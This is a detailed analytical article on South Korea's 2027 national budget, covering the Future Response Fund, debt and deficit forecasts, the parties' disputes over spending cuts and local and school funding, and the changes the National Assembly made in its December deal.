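Whether this is cheaper than borrowing later depends on the kind of downturn. Interest rates usually fall in an ordinary recession, so if the government had kept its debt low, it might borrow for less than the 4.25% it was paying in September 2026. In a financial crisis, investors may demand much higher rates or refuse to lend, and having cash is then worth far more than the interest paid on it. South Korea has reason to take that possibility seriously. Kim Hyun-dong reports that the 2027 budget would finish paying back the public money used in the financial crisis of 1998.

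Park Chang-hwan, a senior official at the budget ministry, defended the reserve to reporters. He said that moving all of it to the general account and spending it would have raised spending growth to more than 27%. He argued that using all of it to reduce debt would have cut total bond sales so much that a proper bond market could not form.

His second argument is exaggerated. The government planned to sell 222.8 trillion won of treasury bonds in 2027, mainly to replace maturing bonds. Without the 104.4 trillion, it would still have sold about 118 trillion, and investors' holdings would have shrunk by about 8 trillion. Halving bond sales in one year could disrupt pension funds and insurers that buy the bonds regularly, but that is a reason to reduce sales gradually.

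The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 0.065 percentage points to 4.378% after the cabinet approved the budget. The Straits Times took this as a sign that the market had expected a deeper cut in bond sales. Kong Dong-rak, an analyst at Daishin Securities, said a bigger cut would have been better for the market. Bond yields were also rising around the world at the time, so the budget was probably not the only cause.

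### The plan to 2030

The fiscal plan that accompanied the budget commits the government to keeping the managed deficit within 3% of GDP until 2030 and the debt in the high 40s as a percentage of GDP. The table shows the planned path, as Financial News reported it.

| Year | Total expenditure (trillion won) | Managed deficit (trillion won) | National debt (trillion won) | Debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
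| 2027 | 820.9 | 3 | 1,519.8 | 48.3 |
| 2028 | 894.6 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2029 | 957.4 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2030 | 1,005.2 | 100 | 1,734 | 49.0 |

Under the government's plan, the deficit would be 2.9% of GDP in 2030, just below the 3% limit. The year with a near-zero deficit is therefore an exception.

The debt ratio looks steadier. Debt was 49% of GDP in 2025 and is forecast to be 49% again in 2030, which the government says is more than 10 percentage points below the path in its previous plan. The forecast implies that GDP will grow by about 4% a year after 2027, before adjusting for inflation. That rate is moderate, but chip prices have raised the level of GDP it starts from. If GDP in 2030 were 5% smaller than planned, debt would be back at 51.6% of GDP.

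Forecasts of the debt-to-GDP ratio have been unreliable. Digital Today notes that the government expected a 2028 ratio of about 50.5% in its 2024 plan, and 56.2% a year later. In April 2026, Financial News' *National Debt Ratio Surging* warned that the debt could reach 60% of GDP by 2030. Five months later, the government forecast 49%. A fall in chip prices could push the forecast back up by just as much.

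Interest payments would rise from 42.8 trillion won in 2027 to more than 53 trillion in 2030. Choi Bo-yoon of the People Power Party cited these figures in the statement that Ra Chang-hyun reported, and said the state would be paying over 110 billion won a day in interest. Lee Kang gives a lower figure for 2027, 35 trillion won, probably because it covers only part of the government's interest costs.

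Interest payments rise sharply in won, but total expenditure grows almost as fast, so interest would take up 5.2% of it in 2027 and 5.3% in 2030. Interest payments could turn out higher than planned. The 42.8 trillion won in interest equals about 2.8% of the debt, because much of the debt dates from years when rates were low. The government has to replace 110.7 trillion won of maturing bonds in 2027, 20.2 trillion more than in 2026, and new bonds carry rates above 4%. Interest payments would therefore rise for years even if the debt stopped growing.

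South Korea also divides national debt by how the state expects to repay it. Some of the debt paid for assets such as loans or foreign currency, which the state can collect or sell. Taxpayers have to repay the rest, which would exceed 1,300 trillion won by 2030, about three-quarters of the total, according to Lee Dae-hee (2026), in *'국민 세금으로 갚는' 적자성 채무*. Bonds that cover the general account's deficit normally count as debt that taxpayers repay. In 2027, however, the new reserve would hold financial assets worth about as much as the new bonds, so the official division would make the state's financial position look somewhat worse than it is.

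### Debt outside the official total

The national debt does not include what state-run companies owe. The finance ministry expects the combined debt of 37 of them to grow from 778.3 trillion won in 2026 to 997.4 trillion in 2030 (The Korea Times, *Korea projects state-run firms' combined debt to hit $728.6 bil.*, 2026). The state housing developer, Korea Land & Housing Corporation, would account for most of the increase and owe 372.8 trillion won by 2030.

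Kim Beom-ju (2026) raised this in *채무비율 낮아져도 빚 부담은 눈덩이* on the day of Lee's speech, along with the growth in government-guaranteed loans. Not all of this should be added to the national debt, because a housing developer owns land and sells homes, and most guarantees never cost the state anything. But the government may have to rescue a company that cannot pay, and it can make its own debt look smaller by having state-run companies borrow for public projects. The 2027 budget does a little of the opposite by giving new capital to the power and water utilities.

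### Is the budget expansionary?

Economists call a budget expansionary if it adds to demand in the economy compared with the year before. Critics called the 2027 budget expansionary because of its rapid growth in spending, but it is not expansionary by the usual measures.

| Measure | 2027 proposal | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenditure compared with the original 2026 budget | +12.8% | Strong expansion |
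| Total expenditure including the 2026 supplementary budget | About +9% | Little change relative to GDP |
| Managed deficit | From 3.9% to 0.1% of GDP | Strong contraction |
| Managed deficit without above-trend revenue | About 5% of GDP | Expansion |

Spending growth is the simplest measure. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) points out in *821조 슈퍼예산에 미래대응기금까지* that the 12.8% increase is larger than the 10.6% increase in the 2009 budget, during the global financial crisis. But some of the increase came in 2026, when the Assembly passed a supplementary budget of 26.2 trillion won. Adding that to the original 2026 budget reduces growth in 2027 to about 9%, nearly the same as GDP growth, so spending would be about 26% of GDP in both years.

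The falling managed deficit suggests the opposite, but it is weak evidence of austerity. Closing a deficit of almost 4% of GDP normally reduces demand, because people and companies pay more tax or receive less from the state. Here the deficit is shrinking because chipmakers are paying more tax on exceptional export profits, which probably has little effect on what South Korean households buy.

Removing the windfall better shows the effect of the government's own choices. Without the 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue the government expected, the managed deficit would be about 162 trillion won, or roughly 5% of GDP. The original 2026 budget included much less of the windfall and had a deficit of 3.9%, so the underlying position weakened by at least a percentage point. This method treats all revenue above the ten-year trend as temporary, though some of it may last. It still suggests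 that the budget was moderately expansionary, but less so than the 12.8% implies.

### Spending more in a boom

Governments are usually advised to save in good years and spend in bad ones. Park Jun-woo said that using higher tax revenue to increase spending while the economy is expanding is typical procyclical policy. Yeom Myeong-bae, an emeritus economist at Chungnam National University, spoke of "fiscal addiction" at a forum held by a People Power Party lawmaker in October. He especially criticized the belief that cash payments could achieve any goal.

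The economy grew fast in 2026. It expanded by 1.0% in the third quarter, and the government expected growth in the mid-3% range for the year, according to *3분기 GDP 1.0% 성장* (Son Ji-hye, 2026). The Investor reports that the Bank of Korea puts potential growth at an average of 2.4% a year for 2026 to 2028, which is much higher than the rate of around 1% given in some coverage of the budget but lower than actual growth in 2026.

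The forecast for 2027 is less clear. In August KDI expected growth to slow from 3.2% in 2026 to 2.2% in 2027, slightly below the central bank's estimate of potential growth, and inflation to ease from 2.7% to 2.2%. Kim Hyun-dong (2026), in *KDI, 올 성장률 3.2%로 대폭 상향*, also reports that KDI attributed more than half of growth in both years to semiconductors and lowered its forecast for new jobs in 2026 from 170,000 to 110,000. Kim Mi-ru, who heads macroeconomic research at KDI, said that most people work for small businesses and would not feel the boom.

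These forecasts partly support Lee's argument about K-shaped growth. An economy can grow quickly because of two chipmakers while shops and builders still have few customers, and public spending in those areas would raise prices less than the headline growth rate suggests. This supports targeted programmes more than a general increase in spending. KDI also warned that growth could slow quickly if worldwide investment in AI weakened, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve.

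Higher spending and higher interest rates were working against each other. Lee said on 1 September, the day the cabinet approved the budget, that a rise in interest rates was unavoidable. Lee Kang describes a possible vicious circle in which government spending pushes up bond yields while the central bank tries to restrain prices, and the government then has to refinance its old bonds at those higher yields. Bank of Korea governor Shin was less worried about the effect on prices.

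In October 2026 the IMF lowered its forecasts for South Korea's government debt, which it now expects to be 51.3% of GDP in 2031, according to Edaily's *IMF, 韓 정부부채 비율 전망치 하향* (2026). The main reason was faster growth in nominal GDP, driven by chip exports, so the IMF's forecast depends on the chip boom in much the same way as the government's.

The IMF and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have called for a stronger medium-term framework with credible fiscal benchmarks. The plan's 3% limit on the managed deficit could serve as one, but it would not have restrained borrowing in 2027, when the government planned to add 107 trillion won to its debt while reporting a deficit of only 0.1% of GDP.

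## Which spending the parties disputed

The People Power Party could have used the fund's reserve to reduce borrowing without cutting any programme. But it also wanted a smaller budget, so it had to name programmes to cut. On 2 November its policy chief, Lim Lee-ja, announced that the party had found serious waste in 158 projects and would cut at least 30 trillion won, mostly from the worst 100. Its examples were job schemes, payments to households and grants to regions, and did not include spending on AI processors or the frontier model.

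### The household programmes

The government proposed 43.3 trillion won for young people, up from 28.2 trillion in 2026, and 117.1 trillion for reducing inequality, up from 85.7 trillion. Park Soo-hyung lists what the money would pay for:

- **Young people:** 720,000 places in work experience, training and other job support, 106,000 homes of the kinds young people prefer, and help with saving, marriage and childbirth.
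- **The poorest households:** a rise in the maximum monthly benefit for a family of four from 2.08 million won to 2.22 million (about $1,600), and a new emergency payment of 300,000 won for households in crisis.
- **People on benefits who can work:** 75,000 places in a programme that helps them support themselves, up from 72,000.

The opposition concentrated on newer programmes and on those open to people who were not poor. Its examples did not include the higher benefits for the poorest households.

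### The 158 projects

The party sorted its targets into five types, as Kim Min-ji reported:

- jobs created for show
- cash payments
- regional projects without detailed plans
- recurring spending from the Future Response Fund
- projects with too little evaluation of their results

It gave eight examples with amounts.

| Project | 2027 proposal (billion won) | The party's objection |
|---|---|---|
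| "Startups for All" | 441 | No proven results, but 17 billion for publicity |
| K-Digital Training | 609 | Too expensive for the number of people who find work |
| K-Youth New Deal Academy | 490 | The same |
| Youth savings accounts | 1,700 | No income limit |
| Rural basic income | 1,166 | Too little evidence that it works |
| Regional growth grants | 3,500 | Unclear plans and rules for sharing the money |
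| Support fund for merged local governments | 2,850 | The same |
| Multipurpose local service centres | 1,501 | The same |

The eight projects total 12.3 trillion won, so cancelling all of them would have provided about two-fifths of the 30 trillion. The party did not publish the full list that day or say how much it would cut from each project. The next day its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, put the planned cuts at 27 trillion won.

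Publicity takes up less than 4% of the startup project's budget, so cutting it would save little. The objection to the savings accounts is more serious. The government adds money to what young people save, and without an income limit, some of it goes to people who would have saved anyway, while people who can't afford to save get nothing. The rural basic income is a pilot to test whether the policy works, but 1.17 trillion won is a lot to spend on a pilot.

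By mid-November the party had added new targets, including projects linked to Lee's "basic society" agenda and the special activity expenses of both the presidential office and a new agency for investigating serious crimes. Lee Han-eol reports that the Democratic Party defended these expenses as necessary for running the institutions. Two years earlier, when it was in opposition, it had removed the same kind of expenses from the budgets of the president's office and the prosecutors.

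The Democratic Party wanted to keep total expenditure at 820.9 trillion won while increasing spending on jobs, housing, small businesses and disaster safety.

### Were the fund's projects old programmes and handouts?

Jeong Jeom-sik, the People Power Party's floor leader, criticised the fund's 45.4 trillion won of project spending. He said that 61 of the projects, worth 18.3 trillion won, were existing programmes with new names, and that 17 trillion won was cash handed out to win favour.

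The first claim is nearly right about the amount of money but overstates the number of projects, since the Assembly's expert staff had counted 53 unchanged projects worth 18.2 trillion won. If these programmes already existed, they were not new spending and added little to the 93 trillion won increase that the party was attacking. Jeong's figure is better evidence that the fund was less of an investment programme than the government claimed.

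Jeong's figure of 17 trillion won is harder to support. It would be 37% of the project money, and Financial News had counted only about 6 trillion won of cash-like programmes in the fund. The whole youth account was worth 13.3 trillion won, including 1.4 trillion for public rental housing. Jeong must have counted a good deal of money from the other accounts, perhaps including grants to local governments, which are not cash payments to voters.

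Kim Min-ji (2026), in *미래대응기금 104조, 2028 총선용 여유자금이냐*, reports that Jeong contrasted the 17 trillion won with the 2 trillion won for chip production. The comparison covers only the fund, so it excludes the 2.6 trillion won in the new semiconductor special account. Private companies pay for most chip plants.

Jeong also argued that cash payments do little to encourage consumption and that expansionary budgets push up prices. These arguments partly conflict, because payments that people do not spend put little pressure on prices.

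### What the People Power Party wanted to add

On 3 November Jang Dong-hyuk presented 11.6 trillion won of spending increases. He said they were small compared with the government's budget but worth several times their cost. The figure comes from Kim Min-ji's *장동혁 "사립대 반값 등록금·월세 50만원 지원"* (2026).

| Area | Increase (trillion won) | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 3.43 | Lower tuition at private universities (2.73), rent and moving costs (0.70) |
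| Public safety | 2.91 | Firefighters' pay and equipment (2.41), protection for crime victims (0.50) |
| Small businesses and farmers | 2.83 | Advice and loans for shops, farmland, crop insurance |
| Jobs | 1.23 | 40 new regional companies (0.98), support for platform workers (0.25) |
| Care and food | 1.20 | Emergency care at night and on holidays, food for poor households |

The tuition plan would lower private university fees to the public university average of between 4 and 5 million won a year. The rent plan would pay up to 500,000 won a month to young people and newlyweds who do not own a home. Firefighters would get another 500,000 won a month in danger pay, and the 410 billion won for this is enough for about 68,000 of them.

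Many of these programmes had features the party criticised in the government's budget. The tuition subsidy alone would cost more than the youth savings accounts, and the state would have to pay it every year. The only exclusion announced was for foreign students, so the subsidy would presumably also help families who could afford the fees. The 40 regional companies would each have capital of 50 billion won, with local governments owning 49%. This plan seems at least as uncertain as the regional projects on the party's own list.

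The two parties were also closer on total spending than their rhetoric suggested. The party that called the government's budget "ultra-expansionary" proposed cutting 27 trillion won and adding 11.6 trillion. Total expenditure would then have been about 805.5 trillion won, 10.7% more than in the original 2026 budget and slightly above the record 10.6% increase of 2009. The party's published plans differed from the government's more in who would receive the money than in how much the state would spend.

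### Why local governments lost 30.5 trillion won

The People Power Party also demanded the return of 30.5 trillion won of local allocation tax. Local governments can spend most of this money as they choose. A formula based on their needs and their own revenue determines how most of it is divided, and richer governments such as Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, receive no ordinary allocation.

The total allocation is normally 19.24% of domestic taxes, but the government's bill left out payments into the fund. The government expected 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue, 19.24% of which is 30.5 trillion won.

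Local governments would still receive their share of revenue up to the trend. The 30.5 trillion won they would lose was additional money from the boom, though existing law entitled them to it. Financial News reported that South Chungcheong province expected to lose 2.6 trillion of 8.5 trillion won. South Gyeongsang would lose 3.37 trillion of about 11.1 trillion, according to the regional broadcaster KNN. Both losses are about 30%.

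The interior ministry consulted local governments on the change, and 62 of them objected or expressed concern, along with the association of mayors and county heads. Kwon Young-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker who obtained the replies, complained that the ministry would not say how much each local government would lose. Their demands varied:

- Gyeonggi objected that local governments would share the losses when tax revenue fell short of the budget, but would gain nothing from revenue above the trend.
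- Busan opposed putting excess revenue into the fund as well, and wanted a clear rule for helping local governments in bad years.
- Gangwon wanted a limit of 70% on the amount transferred to the fund.
- South Gyeongsang warned that regions most dependent on the allocation would suffer most, and asked for a study of the effects first.
- South Chungcheong wanted compensation and an increase in the rate from 19.24% to 22%.

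The higher rate would have recovered only part of the loss. If the allocation fell by about 30% across the country, roughly 70 trillion won would remain, and a rate of 22% would add about 10 trillion. South Chungcheong also wanted local taxes to make up 30% of all tax revenue. Neither proposal would necessarily have raised taxes, since both concerned how to divide existing revenue.

The government answered that the fund would support the regions directly. At talks on 29 September, budget minister Park Hong-geun promised that help for local governments would "never become thinner". But Gangwon's governor, Woo Sang-ho, said afterwards that going ahead with the plan as it stood would be difficult, according to News Tomato's *'최대 200조' 미래대응기금에* (2026). Woo and the other governors at the talks all belong to the ruling Democratic Party, so the complaints did not come only from the opposition.

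The fund's regional projects were worth 10.3 trillion won, about a third of the loss, and some were older programmes. This money also came with more conditions than local governments' allocations, which they can spend as they see fit. Central government decides what a subsidy is for and often requires a local contribution. Kim Gi-rang of the news agency Newspim found that such contributions had been growing while local governments' own projects took up a smaller share of their spending. More subsidies could therefore leave them with less money to use freely.

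Local governments had different interests in the fund. Gyeonggi's governor, Choo Mi-ae, worried that her province would miss out on the 3.5 trillion won of regional growth grants if the government distributed them by the ordinary allocation formula. She proposed distributing 30% as a basic amount for everyone, 40% for balanced development and 30% based on each region's future growth needs. Poorer regions had more reason to prefer the existing formula.

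In mid-October the national association of governors asked the government and the Assembly to keep the existing calculation. Kim Yang-geun reports that the governors also wanted a higher allocation rate, a larger share of taxes and more central money for national programmes that local governments carry out. By early November the Democratic Party was considering extra money for both local governments and schools, according to Seoul Shinmun.

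The People Power Party's demands were difficult to combine. It wanted to use the whole 104.4 trillion won reserve to borrow less and also to return 30.5 trillion to local governments. After the 12.5 trillion the government had already assigned to reducing bond issues, 14.9 trillion of the fund would have been left, less than the 18.3 trillion the party said was going to existing programmes. The party would have had to cut some of those programmes or find money elsewhere. It would also have had to fund its own 11.6 trillion won of increases.

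Some civic groups accepted that the fund would exist but wanted firmer guarantees. After the Assembly passed the law, a national alliance for decentralisation complained that the government would take local money in good years but could choose whether to help in bad ones. The alliance wanted the government to correct this in the decree setting out the detailed rules, the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported on 7 December.

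### The end of the schools' fixed share

The government also wanted to end the rule that gave a fixed share of domestic taxes to local education offices, which run schools separately from local governments. The rule would have been 55 years old in 2027. Under it, the offices received about 21 won of every extra 100 won in tax, whether or not pupil numbers rose.

Suppose the new formula simply combines economic growth, before adjusting for inflation, with the change in the school-age population. If the economy grows by 5% and the number of children falls by 2%, the grant rises by about 3%. Under the old rule, a 40% jump in domestic tax revenue would have raised it by 40%.

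The budget and education ministers had already clashed over the idea in July, when the yearly grant was about 76 trillion won. Choi Yong-jun and Kim Chan-mi (2026), in *76兆 교육교부금 개편 격돌*, report that the grant had kept growing while pupil numbers fell. The government argued that too much education money went to schools and too little to young children, universities and adult learners. Park A-reum (2026), in *초중고 몫 20조 회수해 대학·유치원에*, reports that the government would take back about 20 trillion won from schools. At an Assembly hearing in October, critics of the old system pointed out that education offices had not managed to spend all the money they had.

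Cheon Ho-seong, the education superintendent of North Jeolla province, answered that having fewer pupils does not automatically make schools cheaper to run. A village school that shrinks from 40 children to 30 still needs a building, heating and most of its teachers. According to Park Jong-su, Cheon warned that small rural schools would suffer first and that closures would drive more families away. Schools also do more than they used to, including after-school care, emotional support and special education.

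Cheon was less convincing when he said the fixed share kept education budgets stable through any national difficulty. It protected schools from ministers who wanted to spend the money elsewhere, but not from a fall in tax revenue. The new formula would probably make the grant steadier, though smaller in a boom.

In early October the superintendents also questioned how the government had arrived at a base amount of 75.7 trillion won, and asked it to reserve part of the fund for primary and secondary schools, according to *배수진 친 시도교육감들* (2026) in the US edition of Herald Business. A low base would reduce later grants, because each one builds on it. In November, 21 former superintendents urged the government to keep the tax link and accept a compromise plan for education funding, according to Jang Byung-jin's *역대 교육감 21명 "교육재정 흔들지 말라"* (2026).

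Both major parties accepted the end of the link in their budget deal on 2 December, and education groups called it a change for the worse, according to Park A-reum's *교육계 반발 속* (2026). The People Power Party had fought much harder for local governments than for schools.

Together, the two old rules would have given local governments and schools 40% of the above-trend revenue, or about 63 trillion won. If the 20 trillion won estimate for schools is used, the changes redirected about 50 trillion won away from the two groups. With the same project spending, the old rules would have left a reserve of 41 to 54 trillion won instead of the planned 104.4 trillion, because the rest would have gone to local governments and schools.

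### The charge of favouring Gwangju and South Jeolla

People Power Party members of the Special Committee on Budget and Accounts accused the government of concentrating support on the city of Gwangju and the surrounding province of South Jeolla, a traditional stronghold of the Democratic Party. Gwangju and South Jeolla merged on 1 July 2026 into one special city with 3.2 million people.

On 31 August a government committee set support for the merged city at 5 trillion won for 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *전남광주특별시 지원위 첫 회의* (2026). That is about 1.6 million won (over $1,100) per resident. The support fund for merged local governments would provide 4.35 trillion won, and the other 650 billion would come with tasks transferred to the city. The region was also due to get the southwestern chip cluster, for which the government planned 1.5 trillion won in 2027. Disagreement over the cluster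 held up several standing committees in November, Edaily reported. This was the clearest dispute over chip spending, and it was partly about where the money would go.

The amounts are hard to reconcile. The opposition's list puts the support fund at 2.85 trillion won, 1.5 trillion less than the committee's figure. The cluster money is also 1.5 trillion, so the committee may have included it in the fund. If so, adding the cluster to the 5 trillion would count it twice. Even 2.85 trillion for one region is large compared with the 3.5 trillion in growth grants for the regions in general.

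The city itself seemed unsure it would get the money. On 1 December, Han Hyun-mook (2026) reported in *320만 메가시티… 도약 기대 속 진통 여전* that the promised support was missing from the coming year's budget. A bill to guarantee 4 trillion won a year for five years was still pending in the Assembly. Han may have meant the city's own budget, which Dae Seong-su (2026) put at 22 trillion won in *전남광주통합특별시, 내년 예산안 22조 163억원 편성*.

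The government had offered the support as a reward for merging, which is a better reason than party loyalty. Whether that answers the charge depends on what other regions would get if they merged. The city was also lobbying hard, as local governments usually do during the budget review. In October it reviewed 170 projects for which it wanted more money, aiming to raise its national funding by at least 500 billion won to 14.4 trillion, according to Seoul Shinmun's *내년 국비 5천억원 이상 추가 확보* (2026).

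### How much did the government save?

The government answered accusations of waste by saying it had already made record savings. But the savings it claimed grew from 38.6 trillion won in September to 107.2 trillion won, across 6,476 projects, in Lee's November speech. Both figures include the roughly 2,100 projects the government abolished.

The 107.2 trillion won figure cannot consist only of discretionary savings like those announced in September. The government said that the 38.6 trillion won in savings met its target of a 15% cut, which implies about 257 trillion won of discretionary spending before the cut. Saving 107.2 trillion won from that would have required a cut of more than 40%.

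Most of the missing 68.6 trillion won may be money that local governments and schools would have received under the old rules. The two changes account for 50 to 63 trillion won. The law required both payments, so they would not count as discretionary spending. In June, before announcing either change, the government was planning 50 trillion won of restructuring in total. Kim Gi-rang (2026) argued at the time, in *901개 사업 정리로 충분할까*, that closing individual projects would not be enough without reforming mandatory spending.

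Lee may instead have counted the full budgets of projects that the government only reduced or reorganised. Moving old programmes into the fund could also have added to the total. Reports of the speech don't break down the 107.2 trillion won, so it is unclear how much of it was waste that the government eliminated.

Kim Hyun-dong reports that the government spent the savings on its own priorities and that total expenditure rose by 93 trillion won. If the smaller figure, 38.6 trillion won, was a real cut, new and expanded programmes must have cost about 132 trillion won. The opposition's 27 trillion won of cuts would have been about a fifth of that.

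## What the National Assembly changed

The Special Committee's budget subcommittee began deciding on cuts and increases on 16 November, sixteen days before the constitutional deadline. The People Power Party wanted a smaller budget and no Future Response Fund, while the Democratic Party wanted to keep the fund and the proposed total. The budget the Assembly passed on 2 December was larger than either party had asked for, and the fund had grown by almost a quarter.

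### How the parties reached a deal

The parties were also fighting over other bills. A plenary session planned for 12 November did not take place, and the Democratic Party wanted one on the 19th. It hoped to pass changes to broadcasting and housing law and a bill honouring people who took part in the democracy movement. Lee Han-eol reports that the People Power Party threatened to filibuster the democracy movement bill. The Democratic Party considered ending filibusters by vote, which would have let it pass one bill a day during the weeks meant for the budget.

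After the Special Committee's talks failed on 30 November, floor leaders Han Byung-do of the Democratic Party and Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party took over. They met on the morning of 1 December with one deputy each, and continued that afternoon with their parties' lead members on the Special Committee and a vice budget minister. According to Cho Jung-hoon's *내년 예산 '극적 합의'* (2026), they could not agree on how freely the government should run the fund or whether to use it to repay bonds, and some observers expected them to miss the deadline.

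The negotiators reached a deal the next morning. The fund would go ahead, but with tighter limits on ministers and a legal basis for repaying bonds from its savings. Budget minister Park Hong-geun, whose government had to consent to the increases, joined the negotiators for the announcement.

| Issue | People Power Party's demand | Position of the government or Democratic Party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
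| Spending cuts | 27 trillion won | No net cut | 6.2 trillion |
| Spending increases | 11.6 trillion | Only if cuts elsewhere paid for them | 10.3 trillion |
| Future Response Fund | Scrap it | Keep it | Kept |
| Further reduction in debt | 50 trillion | None | 5 trillion fewer bonds |
| Local governments | Return 30.5 trillion | Support them through the fund | 15.8 trillion |
| Changes to the fund's spending without a vote | None, since there would be no fund | Up to 30% | Up to 20% |

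The 50 trillion won figure comes from Jeong's own account of the talks. It was already a retreat from his party's earlier demand to use the whole reserve to reduce borrowing.

The Democratic Party had enough seats to pass the government's bill alone, so the opposition could not force any changes. The opposition did best on the 30% limit and local money, where the ruling party already had doubts. It got little or nothing on issues that united the ruling party, such as creating the fund and avoiding deep cuts.

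The final budget set total expenditure at 825.0 trillion won, more than both the government's proposal of 820.9 trillion and the roughly 805.5 trillion implied by the People Power Party's plan. Both sides wanted increases, and the fund's reserve could pay for them without new bonds or equally large cuts. *與, 정부 미래기금 지켜내고* (Park Yu-bin, 2026) describes the deal as an exchange of core demands and reports doubts about whether the extra spending was financially sound.

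### The proposal and the final budget

| Measure | Government's proposal | Final budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenditure (trillion won) | 820.9 | 825.0 | +4.1 |
| Growth from the original 2026 budget | 12.8% | 13.3% | +0.5 points |
| Science ministry's AI budget (trillion won) | 9.42 | 9.4 | Almost none |
| Future Response Fund, total (trillion won) | 162.3 | 201.5 | +39.2 |
| Fund projects (trillion won) | 45.4 | 39.0 | −6.4 |
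| Fund reserve (trillion won) | 104.4 | 129.2 | +24.8 |
| Reduction in bond issues (trillion won) | 12.5 | 17.5 | +5.0 |
| National debt (trillion won) | 1,519.8 | 1,509.5 | −10.3 |
| National debt (% of GDP) | 48.3 | 48.0 | −0.3 points |

The budget totals 825.026 trillion won, according to Lee Byung-hoon (2026) in *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과*. The Assembly's net increase of 4.13 trillion won is the largest on record, according to Kim Deok-jun (2026) in *내년부터 첫째 낳으면 현금 1000만 원 지급*. Two years earlier, the Democratic Party used its majority to cut about the same amount from another president's budget.

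The net increase of 4.1 trillion won is only 0.5% of the proposal, and the cuts and increases added together come to 16.5 trillion won, or 2%. The review changed the Future Response Fund much more than it changed the rest of the budget.

The debt forecast fell by 10.3 trillion won, while the parties agreed to cut bond issues for 2027 by a further 5 trillion won. The government may also be selling fewer bonds in 2026, as Lim Yong-woo reports that 5 trillion won of that year's excess revenue will go towards reducing bond issues. If this is separate from the cut agreed for 2027, the two reductions would account for nearly all of the fall. National debt will still be about 97 trillion won higher than the official figure for 2026.

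### Why the fund grew while its projects shrank

The September plan for the fund did not include the 56.2 trillion won of excess revenue from domestic taxes in 2026. Lim reports how the government plans to divide this money:

- 10.8 trillion won goes to local governments.
- 5 trillion won reduces bond issues.
- Up to 40.4 trillion won goes into the Future Response Fund, after the government has covered shortfalls in other accounts and funds.

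Excess revenue covers all of the fund's 39.2 trillion won growth and leaves about 1.2 trillion for the shortfalls and other adjustments. Strictly speaking, only about a fifth of the final fund is excess revenue. Most of the rest is above-trend revenue forecast for 2027, although The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) describes the whole fund as a way to redirect "excess tax revenue" from chips.

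Project spending fell because the Assembly moved 11 projects, worth 6.9 trillion won, to other parts of the budget. It also added five new projects. The table shows the effect on the fund's four project accounts.

| Project account | Proposal (trillion won) | Final (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| Growth engines | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Regions | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 7.6 | 9.0 |

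The youth account lost more than half its money. The general account took over the child allowance and the grants for marriage and childbirth, and the state's housing fund took over rental housing for young people. The relocation of public bodies to the regions was another of the 11 projects. The education account grew mainly because the Assembly added 1 trillion won to repair old school buildings.

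Growth engines now make up 35% of the fund's project spending, up from 31%, although the amount spent on them is slightly lower. The fund therefore looks more like the investment fund the government described. Park Kwang-on reports the criticism that moving so many projects showed nobody had checked whether they needed to be in the fund.

### Which cuts were real

The 14.1% fall in the fund's project spending makes the Assembly seem much stricter than it was, because the state still has to pay for the projects that moved.

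The Assembly must have cut at least 0.5 trillion won from the projects that stayed. Taking 6.9 trillion won of transferred projects out of the original 45.4 trillion and adding the 1 trillion for schools gives 39.5 trillion, but the final figure is just under 39 trillion. The cuts were larger if the other four new projects were expensive. Much of the real saving may have come from the growth account, which fell by about 0.5 trillion.

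It is also unclear how much of the 6.2 trillion won cut from the whole budget was actually saved. If officials had counted every transferred project as a cut in one place and an increase in another, the cuts would have totaled at least 6.9 trillion won, so they must have left out some transfers, but they may have included others. The 6.2 trillion won is therefore best read as an upper limit on the real savings, and even that is less than a quarter of what the People Power Party wanted to cut.

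The parties' agreement named many programmes that would get more money but none that would get less. At least one of the opposition's eight published examples of waste, the 1.7 trillion won for youth savings accounts without an income limit, seems to have stayed in the budget. Do Soo-hwa (2026) reports in *금융위 내년 예산 9.6조 확정* that the final budget includes 1.68 trillion won to help young people build savings, and that the ordinary type of account will have no income test.

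### Where the other 15.8 trillion won went

In the government's proposal, the fund's three uses added up exactly to its total. In the final version they do not:

- Projects: 39.0 trillion won
- Reducing bond issues: 17.5 trillion won
- Reserve: 129.2 trillion won
- Total: 185.7 trillion won

This is 15.8 trillion won less than the fund's 201.5 trillion. The parties also agreed to give local governments 15.8 trillion won, which may account for the difference.

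The match is probably a coincidence. The 2026 excess revenue provides 10.8 trillion won of the money for local governments, and Lim subtracts that amount before the rest of the revenue enters the fund. If the 10.8 trillion won had gone through the fund, the total would have been well over 201.5 trillion won. Only the remaining 5 trillion won of local support could be part of the gap.

Lim mentions three other payments that fit better. Funding of 6.9 trillion won moved with the 11 transferred projects, the Assembly used 4.1 trillion for its net spending increase, and the government plans to give the housing fund 5 trillion. These add up to 16 trillion won, close enough to 15.8 trillion for rounding to explain the difference. But if the fund also pays the last 5 trillion won for local governments, the total is too high. In that case, the government may be counting its support for the housing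 fund as part of the reserve, for example because it is a loan.

If the first explanation is right, the Future Response Fund will still pay for the child allowance and the other transferred projects in 2027, although it no longer runs them. In later years, the money would have to come from the general account.

### The amended fund law

On the same night as the budget, the Assembly passed an amended version of the law creating the fund. Ministers can now change each major item of the fund's spending by up to 20% without a vote, the same limit that applies to most project funds. The fund has 39 trillion won of projects, so they could change at most 7.8 trillion won this way, compared with 13.6 trillion under the proposal. About three-quarters of the reduction comes from the lower limit and the rest from the smaller project budget.

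If ministers kept total project spending the same, they could move at most 3.9 trillion won between items. Lim reports that critics still call the fund ministers' pocket money because its major items run to trillions of won. If the 4.7 trillion won frontier AI model programme counts as one item, for example, the government could add or remove about 0.9 trillion won without asking the Assembly.

The second change lets the government repay bonds from the reserve. Park Kwang-on notes that the 20% limit does not apply to these repayments, so ministers could spend far more than 7.8 trillion won on them. The People Power Party had complained that ministers would have too much freedom over the fund, and this change gives them more. But money used to repay bonds cannot be spent on projects, so the opposition has little reason to object.

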